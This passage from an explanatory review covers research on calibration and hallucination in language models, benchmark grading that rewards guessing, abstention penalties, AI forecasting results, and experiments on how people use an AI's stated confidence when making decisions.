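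Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. Kalai and Vempala note that this reduces hallucination but makes calibration somewhat worse. Moon found that training on human or automated preferences between answers raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 percentage points in four families of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). The loss of calibration may be partly reversible. Moon cites a 2022 finding that models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated until researchers tuned a single temperature, the same correction that fixed the overconfident rain forecaster.

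### How the models of 2026 perform

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 unpublished questions with four options each, and had them state a probability for every answer. The questions involved spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
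|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer with internet access | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than they would have had by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored about the same as a model that always stated 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time. The study treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but the score also rewards knowledge, so the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model at 83%, and a weaker model partly reflects what they know. Whether a model's confidence is too high or too low is better evidence of its calibration. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was somewhat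 underconfident on all four types of question.

Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* reports newer models' results on a different test, AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models may decline to answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining counts as zero. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, so it must have answered about 24% wrongly and declined at most 9%. It therefore gave a wrong answer to most of the questions it did not answer correctly, instead of declining.

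On the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model, at 79%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

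Anthropic reports in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, so more training does not always make a model decline more. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

Models have some ability to decline questions they would get wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) first made reasoning models answer every question and then let them decline. In all sixteen combinations of model and question set, they declined more often on questions they had previously got wrong. The models included Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

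Stated confidence can still be badly miscalibrated in a specialised field. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 1,000 legal questions that asked which court holding fitted a passage. When the researchers removed the correct holding, Luna still picked a holding 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Its ECE was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two separate scorers. Ignoring answers with a stated confidence below 90% removed many of the wrong picks, but finding such a threshold requires questions with known answers.

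### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because of how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore never scores worse than declining, and a model that is only 10% sure gets 0.1 points on average by guessing. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

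Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by such scores. A method that made a model more honest could therefore appear to make it worse. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

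They also tested a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice and checked whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined. The table shows GPT-5's results, with the shares of wrong and declined answers calculated from the two published scores.

| GPT-5 on SimpleQA | Single answer | Declining when two answers disagree |
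|---|---|---|
| Right | 49% | 42% |
| Wrong | 44% | 14% |
| Declined | 7% | 44% |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 per error | 0.05 | 0.28 |

The remedy removed about two-thirds of the errors, but a developer who judged it only by accuracy would have rejected it. The same was true of Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

### A penalty that sets the bar

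The proposed solution is to take points away for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Let t be the confidence above which the model should answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore pays only if p is greater than t. For a bar of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.)

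| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Deciding when a model should decline to answer means setting a decision threshold, as described in the first section. Here, a wrong answer is a false positive and a withheld right answer is a false negative.

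A model can do well on such a test without stating any probability, by answering when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold t and declining otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and examiners can check it by asking the same questions at several values of t.

When the prompt in the 2026 experiment included the rule, the four models declined more often as the bar rose. At a penalty of 1, including the rule raised GPT-5's score for single answers from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero because they answered many questions on which their chance of being right was below the bar. They would have scored higher by declining every question.

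### Objections and replies

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can always decline to answer when it is uncertain. Some people infer the opposite from a theorem about pretraining, but the theorem applies to pretrained models that imitate the distribution of their training text, and later training can change how they respond to questions they cannot answer. Web search helps, but better knowledge alone would not solve the problem, because some facts are unpublished and a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing about them.

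A more practical objection is that users rarely state a threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine does not specify a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and also that real errors differ in how much harm they do. They reply that examiners would never agree on the true harm of each error, whereas a stated penalty is objective even if somewhat arbitrary. Doing well across a range of penalties shows that a model can adjust to a stated penalty. These tests don't show whether it would choose a sensible threshold when nobody states one.

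Moon's results raise doubts about whether models follow the stated threshold at all. Twelve versions of small open models answered short factual questions under the proposed rule. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased the share further, but it fell by less than one percentage point. Without the line, some models declined questions at a low threshold but answered the same questions at a higher one.

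The models' poor knowledge of their own abilities explains only part of this. In another test, Moon told them the exact probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare that number with the bar. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the bar and 1 means following the rule. Small models may be bad at this, and the leading models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did respond to the bar. Even so, a model that declines often may be reacting to the wording rather than the stakes.

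Applying the threshold t outside the model can avoid this problem. Software gets an answer and a recalibrated P(True) from the model and shows the answer only if the probability exceeds t, so raising t can never increase the number of answers shown. In Moon's tests, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50%, provided the recalibration used the same kind of questions.

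The experiments show that ordinary grading favours models that guess and that penalties for wrong answers favour models that decline. The largest gap in the argument is that the experiments do not show how much hallucination would fall if the leading tests changed their grading, because developers have other reasons to train models that answer, such as users who dislike refusals.

### Training models to state honest probabilities

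Developers can also reward good probabilities directly. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns the most reward. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives no reason to state an honest confidence. Suppose the model instead states a confidence c, and the reward is

y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)². This is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, and it then rises with p, so the model is also rewarded for finding better answers.

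Both the point for a correct answer and the Brier score are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect result by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but if it replaced the Brier score, an absurd answer could again score better than a sincere one, even with the point for being correct. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, would earn 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while an absurd answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

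Tang and Chen tested the logarithmic score in a different kind of training, in which the model learns from examples with known answers. They trained two versions of the same medical model on the same images. One learned to write its answer as text, while the other learned to give a probability to each possible answer and was scored on those probabilities. In three of the four types of task, the measured miscalibration was 9 to 126 times smaller in the version that gave probabilities. The version that wrote text did better on the fourth, counting blood cells. In classifying images, balanced accuracy was 69% for the version that gave probabilities and 65% for the version that wrote text.

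Both versions learned from a logarithmic score, which was applied to tokens in the first and to the medical decision itself in the second. A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities only for the quantity it scores, which is also why good next-word probabilities do not give good probabilities that a statement is true. The comparison is not a perfect test of this explanation, because the second version also got more training signals from each image and had an extra trained component.

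Training a model to decline is less dependable. Moon cites research in which a model trained by reinforcement learning with the option to decline ended up declining everything. Moon also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on decisions at two thresholds, and it did not follow other thresholds consistently.

### Long answers, long tasks and unfamiliar subjects

Most of this evidence comes from short questions with one right answer, but a biography may contain 50 separate claims. If each has a 98% chance of being true and the errors are independent, the biography has only a 36% chance of containing no errors, though on average it contains one. A reader can't tell from either percentage which claim to check. In their theory, Kalai and colleagues count any response with at least one falsehood as an error, but they acknowledge that it would be more natural to consider the number of falsehoods.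 A confidence level for each claim would be more useful, but the claims often depend on one another. If the model has confused two people with the same name, most of the biography may be wrong.

Tasks with many steps have the same problem, and errors in one step can also affect later ones. If a task has ten independent steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed about 60% of the time. The real rate may be higher if the model catches and fixes its mistakes, or lower if an early misunderstanding makes every later step pointless. In that case, confidence in each step is a poor guide to the result, because the model can carry out every step correctly towards the wrong goal.

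Recalibrating for unfamiliar subjects is difficult because every method relies on past questions. Moon adjusted P(True) on one set of trivia questions and used it on another that included many obscure subjects. With the bar set at 75%, the external threshold then did worse than simply telling the models they could abstain. This is another case of distribution shift, which is harder to spot in a chatbot than in a hospital because users can ask about anything and seldom report whether the answer was right.

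### Forecasts of world events

Forecasts of real events avoid some of these problems. If an event has not happened yet, the answer cannot be in the training text, and the outcome later shows who was right. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. Half of the overall score comes from "market" questions, taken from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The other half comes from "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices.

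Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives the latest results, from July 2026. The best system, from Cassi AI, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first to rank above them on market questions. It searches for current information, combines forecasts from several models, and has another model review the reasoning. On a preliminary leaderboard with only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

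The human forecasts date from 2024, so comparing them with newer systems depends on statistical adjustments for differences in question difficulty. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that most of the questions with known outcomes are short-term. Good Judgment employs superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result, but the point is correct and applies to any new forecasting test.

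A second forecasting contest had a similar result. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals, scored individually, still beat every AI system.

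Some of the AI systems' apparent skill could come from copying market prices. ForecastBench shows them the current price for market questions, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* calculated that repeating the price would score 70.9% on ForecastBench's scale, where always answering 50% scores 50% and perfect forecasts score 100%. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly lower than that, so most systems would have improved by copying. Cassi's system scored 5.7 points more than the price, and the superforecasters scored 4.7 points more. Cassi's lead over the price is evidence of some skill of its own, but it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of entries tested.

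These rankings use the Brier score or a version of it, so they don't show separately whether the probabilities are calibrated. *AI forecasting in 2026* tests calibration more directly. Applying Platt scaling to the forecasts of AI systems in Metaculus contests improved their Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Platt scaling cannot improve discrimination, so the gain came from better calibration. The gain is substantial, given that the whole gap between superforecasters and the best model in Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* was 0.017, though on different questions. Among the winning systems in one contest, those that capped their most extreme probabilities tended to do better, which suggests that overconfidence was part of the problem.

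Some of the forecasts that would be most useful also can't be fully checked against outcomes. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party wins, so nobody learns what would have happened under the other, and half of the forecast can't be scored.

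## Experiments on how people use an AI's stated confidence

A language model may have a fairly good estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, but users usually see only the answer. Even when a system displays its confidence, people may misread the number or be unable to act on it. Researchers have varied what people see alongside an AI's answer to test whether better confidence estimates lead to better decisions.

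### What readers can tell from an answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared three language models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. The 301 participants, all in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

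| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | Readers of ordinary explanations | Readers when wording matched confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| PaLM 2 | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | ECE | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Readers of ordinary explanations did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Part of this overestimate arose because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini answered 63% of the study's questions correctly, compared with 85% of a larger sample, so someone who expected its usual accuracy would have been too optimistic.

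Longer explanations also made readers more confident without helping them spot errors. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which explanations began with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's confidence. The researchers then kept only the responses for which the phrase matched the model's confidence. They chose the cut-offs between phrases using the same data, which makes the result look better than it should, but for GPT-3.5 the average over all cut-offs was still better than the result with ordinary explanations.

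Yet matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if a person can find a better one, check another source or decline to answer. These participants had to choose an answer and seldom knew the subject.

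These are old models, but newer evidence suggests that models' own confidence is still an imperfect guide to which answers are correct. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers by confidence is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, across models and methods. In its example, a model that withholds doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% must also withhold more than half of its correct answers. Even a reader who understood the model's confidence perfectly would face the same trade-off.

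### When high confidence means a right answer

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants first answered alone, then saw a suggestion from a simulated AI with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles.

Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) when the AI's confidence was what the study calls well calibrated, and by 2 points (0 to 4) when it was miscalibrated. Because everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order, differences between the puzzles may explain some of this gap.

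The study calls a single suggestion "calibrated" if it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, which is not the usual meaning. By that standard, a forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time is miscalibrated in the other 20% of cases. The 20-point gain is therefore what people could achieve if an AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The 2-point gain is for confidence that is always high on wrong answers and low on right ones. Real systems fall between these extremes, and making one better calibrated in the usual sense would not necessarily bring it closer to perfect separation.

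The experiment clearly shows that people follow confident advice. Fregosi and colleagues measured automation bias on a scale where 1 means that people who start with the right answer abandon it for wrong advice as often as they keep it. The figure was 0.46 when the wrong advice came with high confidence and 0.14 with low confidence. But when correct advice came with low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer kept it far more often than they corrected it.

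People also seldom notice that an AI's confidence is misleading. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants with an overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and only 29% of those with an underconfident AI recognised the underconfidence. The overconfident AI also led to more overreliance, with a "misuse rate" of 41%, compared with 28% for a well-calibrated one. Developers therefore can't count on users to correct for poor calibration.

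### Probabilities compared with explanations

An AI can also give its reasons, which a person may be able to check. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with science and engineering students, who earned money for each correct answer.

In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by finding a missing panel. They answered alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence stayed flat after the AI's answer but rose after the explanation.

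In the second experiment, researchers divided 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave them similar puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six out of ten. Students without AI got 25% right, and those with it got 54–61%, depending on what they saw besides the AI's answer. The group that saw the AI's probability for every option had the highest accuracy, but the differences between the four AI groups were not statistically significant.

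The study also measured error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that students replaced with the right one. It was 38% for those who saw probabilities and 16% for those who saw explanations written by a language model. The variation across the four groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), and with only 20 people in each group, the result is weak evidence for or against a real difference.

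Using the probabilities in a simple rule would have produced more accurate answers than showing them to the students did. The rule accepted the AI's answer if the AI's top two probabilities were far enough apart and otherwise kept the student's answer. Applied afterwards to the group that had seen probabilities, it would have raised accuracy from 61% to 70%. This calculation reused existing answers, so the rule would need testing on new participants.

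The third experiment used ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with 80 students in four groups. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers and again got six of the ten right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed correct advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| Probability of each option | 55% | 35% | 47% |
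| Explanation by a human expert | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89% | 48% | 73% |

Here the AI's explanations were clearly best, and only the students who saw them did better than the AI alone. Cohen and colleagues report significant differences in both recovery and accuracy, but they print the same test statistic for both, so one may be a misprint. Even the best group did not correct more than half of the AI's errors.

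The probabilities did not help, partly because ChatGPT-5 often gave wrong answers a very high probability. Readers also cannot check a bare "98%" against the text of a question, as they can a verbal argument. In the visual puzzles, the probabilities came from a different model, which spread them more widely across the options. The two experiments also differed in the task and the quality of the explanations, so they cannot show which difference mattered most.

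### A track record on similar cases

A system's overall accuracy is easy to display but is little help in judging a particular case. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 272 people that compared five ways of presenting an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve participants' decisions, but telling them how well it had done on past cases like the current one did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

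Suppose an AI is right on 90% of all scans but only 60% of scans with a metal implant, and it states 95% confidence in its reading of a scan with an implant. That confidence looks reasonable next to the overall figure, but the figure for similar scans gives the doctor a reason to look again. This is the same idea as calibration within groups, except that the person sees the group's record and makes the correction.

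Finding enough similar cases is difficult. If the AI was right on 15 of 20 similar cases, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Defining "similar" more broadly gives a more precise figure, but it may fit the current case less well.

Participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the system better. Gurney and colleagues suggest that when people learn how much to rely on an AI, they learn more from experience with it than from explanations.

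### Wrong advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied what happens when an AI gives an answer without a confidence score. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them.

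The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a model trained mostly on text would invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong, which let them separate the effect of having advice from the benefit of good advice. In the first four experiments, participants chose whether to see the AI's answer, while in the last it appeared automatically.

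In some groups, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "I don't know" earned nothing. The table gives the shares without and with AI.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Said "I don't know": no AI / AI | Answered correctly: no AI / AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% / 6% | – |
| 1b | No | 44% / 3% | – |
| 2 | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
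| 3 | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

Access to AI almost eliminated "I don't know" responses in every experiment. In the second, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without AI or money at stake, their confidence averaged 30, close to the 28% of answers they got right. With AI, it averaged 76, although they got only 10% right.

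Money made people more careful. They asked for advice on fewer of the six questions, by an average of 0.5 in the second experiment and 0.7 in the third. In all three experiments with payments, those with AI gave more correct answers when money was at stake. They said "I don't know" more often in the third and fourth experiments, where every question came with a reminder of the payments. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payments on saying "I don't know", but they found no sign of this.

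Even with the payments, people still did not come close to the best strategy, which was to answer only when the chance of being right was above 50%. In the third experiment, the shares in the table imply that participants with AI lost about 6 cents per question, while those without it lost about half a cent.

It's less clear how much of this was poor judgment. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain the results because the advice was wrong. But participants could not have known that the questions were designed to make the AI fail. Someone who reasonably expects an AI to be right 80% of the time should answer rather than say "I don't know", even with the penalty. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, were often right on five of the six questions. The drop in correct answers is stronger evidence of harm, because it means some people gave up answers they would otherwise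 have got right. Nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" responses fall as much when the advice is usually correct, or whether a low confidence score would bring them back.

### Calibrating the AI to the person's own confidence

How people use an AI's confidence depends on their confidence in their own answers. In the first experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82% of the time if their own confidence was at the lowest level and 36% if it was at the highest. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found that people were more likely to rely on an AI wrongly when their self-confidence did not match their accuracy, and that showing them the AI's confidence did not by itself improve their performance.

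Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, assume that a sensible person becomes more willing to act when either the AI's confidence or their own rises. They prove that in some situations nobody who behaves this way can make the best decisions, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated.

A contrived example with 400 patients shows why. The table gives the number who have a disease in each group of 100.

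| | AI says 30% | AI says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor less suspicious | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Doctor more suspicious | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because 60 of the 200 patients given 30% have the disease, as do 120 of the 200 given 60%. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, since the disease is more common among patients the doctor suspects more strongly of having it. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best policy is to treat the two groups in which more than half have the disease, which results in 100 errors. But that means treating a patient the doctor strongly suspects of having the disease when the AI gives 30% and not when it gives 60%. A doctor who follows the natural rule will make at least 120 errors.

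The proposed solution, human alignment, requires the frequency of the event not to fall when both confidences rise or stay the same. Let b be the AI's confidence and h the person's. If b₁ ≤ b₂ and h₁ ≤ h₂, then

P(event | b₁, h₁) − P(event | b₂, h₂) ≤ α

Here α is the largest violation allowed, though the full definition also ignores a small share of cases. Some natural rule then has an average loss that exceeds the best possible by at most α × (C_FN + 1.5 × C_FP), where C_FN and C_FP are the losses from a missed event and a needless action. With perfect alignment, α is zero, so some natural rule is as good as any other rule.

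Developers can use multicalibration to achieve alignment, with groups defined by the person's confidence. The person first states their confidence without seeing the AI's. The developers sort past cases by that confidence, divide each group into bins by the AI's original score, and calculate how often the event happened in each bin. For each new case, the system displays the frequency for the matching bin. In the example, it would change the AI's 30% and 60% to 0% and 80% for a less suspicious doctor, and to 60% and 40% for a more suspicious one.

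The new number already includes the doctor's opinion, so the doctor should compare it directly with the decision threshold. Adjusting it again for their own suspicion would count the same evidence twice, as radiologists did with chest X-rays. The method also requires enough past cases at every level of the doctor's confidence, and it probably has to be recalibrated for doctors whose judgment differs.

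Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked their theory against 15,063 existing predictions by 471 people. The table shows the largest violation of alignment in each task, in percentage points, and the AUROC of the predictions.

| Task | Largest violation | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a city | 1 | 0.844 | 0.790 | 0.847 |
| Dating a painting | 6 | 0.867 | 0.727 | 0.820 |
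| Detecting sarcasm | 22 | 0.899 | 0.825 | 0.865 |
| Guessing whether income is above $50,000 | 30 | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.799 |

People with AI did better than the AI alone only in the task with the best alignment, as the theory would suggest. But the advantage was tiny, and in the task with the worst alignment they did almost as well as the AI alone. The four tasks also differ in many other ways, so we can't conclude that alignment caused the difference, and the two researchers call for a proper experiment.

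*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants, in four groups of about 100, guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile they could only partly see. The researchers controlled alignment by changing the mix of visible red and black cards according to the AI's confidence. Alignment affected how useful the AI was. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds a proof that perfect alignment can make the best decision rule faster to learn. Using data from two studies of people, it also reports that a learning procedure that assumed perfect alignment could still do better than one that did not, even when alignment was only approximate.

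### Conformal prediction: a set of answers instead of a number

Conformal prediction gives people a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk and others developed it in the 1990s. The simplest version uses an existing model and past cases that the model was not trained on.

Suppose a model gives probabilities for four diseases, A to D, and a clinic has nine past patients with known diagnoses. The clinic wants sets of diseases that contain the right one 80% of the time.

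1. For each past patient, calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true disease. Suppose the nine scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90.
2. Find the position of the cut-off in this list, k = (n + 1) × (target rate), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.60.
3. For a new patient, include every disease whose score would be 0.60 or less, which means every disease with a probability of at least 40%.

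If the model gives a new patient 11% for A, 46% for B, 2% for C and 41% for D, the set is {B, D}. A patient with 93% for B gets the set {B}. With a target of 90%, the cut-off is the ninth score, 0.90. Every disease with at least 10% is then included, so the first patient's set grows to {A, B, D}. A target of 95% would need at least 19 past patients.

The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the others, their score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest eight is therefore 80% (or slightly more if scores tie). This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce large sets. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes the full version, which retrains the model with each possible answer for the new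 case. This avoids holding back past cases but takes much more computing. Both versions lose their guarantee under distribution shift.

The guarantee is an average over cases. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 900 are easy to diagnose and 100 are hard. If the sets contain the right disease for 850 of the easy patients and 50 of the hard ones, the overall rate is 90%, but the rate for hard patients is only 50%. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains a set {B, D} at the 95% level as meaning that the disease is B or D with 95% probability, but the guarantee doesn't support that claim for an individual patient. When no disease has a high enough probability, the method can even produce an empty set, which cannot contain the right disease.

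Prediction sets can leave out rare diseases especially often, because these misses hardly affect the average. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) illustrates this with two simulated users who identify plants and animals. One always recognises the right answer if it is in the set, and the other picks from the set at random. The first user's accuracy on a species is how often the set includes that species when it is the right answer. If the sets nearly always leave out a rare species, even this user will nearly always misidentify it. The second user also does worse with larger sets, and has at most a 50% chance of being right with a set of two. Setting a separate cut-off for each species would protect the rare ones, but it requires enough past examples of each and can make the sets larger.

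*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) cites studies by Straitouri and colleagues (2023), Cresswell and colleagues (2024) and Zhang and colleagues (2024) as evidence that prediction sets help people make decisions. It adds that the methods have so far had less practical impact than their technical progress would suggest.

Prediction sets suit some decisions better than others. According to one theoretical result, they are particularly suitable for people who are averse to risk. A doctor who sees the set {B, D}, meaning that the diagnosis is probably B or D, might choose a treatment that is acceptable for both diseases over one that is excellent for B but dangerous for D. But a set doesn't show how likely each answer is, and it may leave out a disease with a 5% probability. If that disease is a cancer that warrants treatment at any probability above 3%, the doctor needs to know the probability.

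### Should displays correct for how people misperceive probability?

People often treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes this with a weighting function:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight a person gives it when deciding, and γ sets the strength of the distortion, with γ = 1 meaning no distortion. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2026) proposes reversing the function, so that the system displays the number that will feel like the calibrated probability. The table shows the effect with γ = 0.61, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate for gains.

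| Calibrated probability | Weight if shown as it is | Number to show so that the weight is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 26% | 12% |
| 50% | 42% | 65% |
| 80% | 61% | 95% |

In one experiment, participants used a model's predictions about rain or about loan applications. Each saw the raw probabilities, calibrated ones, a corrected version of either, or corrected probabilities paired with random outcomes. Calibration alone hardly changed the correlation between people's actions and the predictions, but calibration with the correction increased it significantly in both tasks. Participants reported the least trust in the model when outcomes were random, and their reported trust did not differ significantly among the other displays.

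The argument for the correction is that a number matters only through its effect on decisions. If people give an AI too little weight, as the radiologists did, a more extreme number could improve their decisions. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI look more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy. But Nizri and colleagues measured agreement with the model, and more agreement improves decisions only when people would otherwise have followed the model too little.

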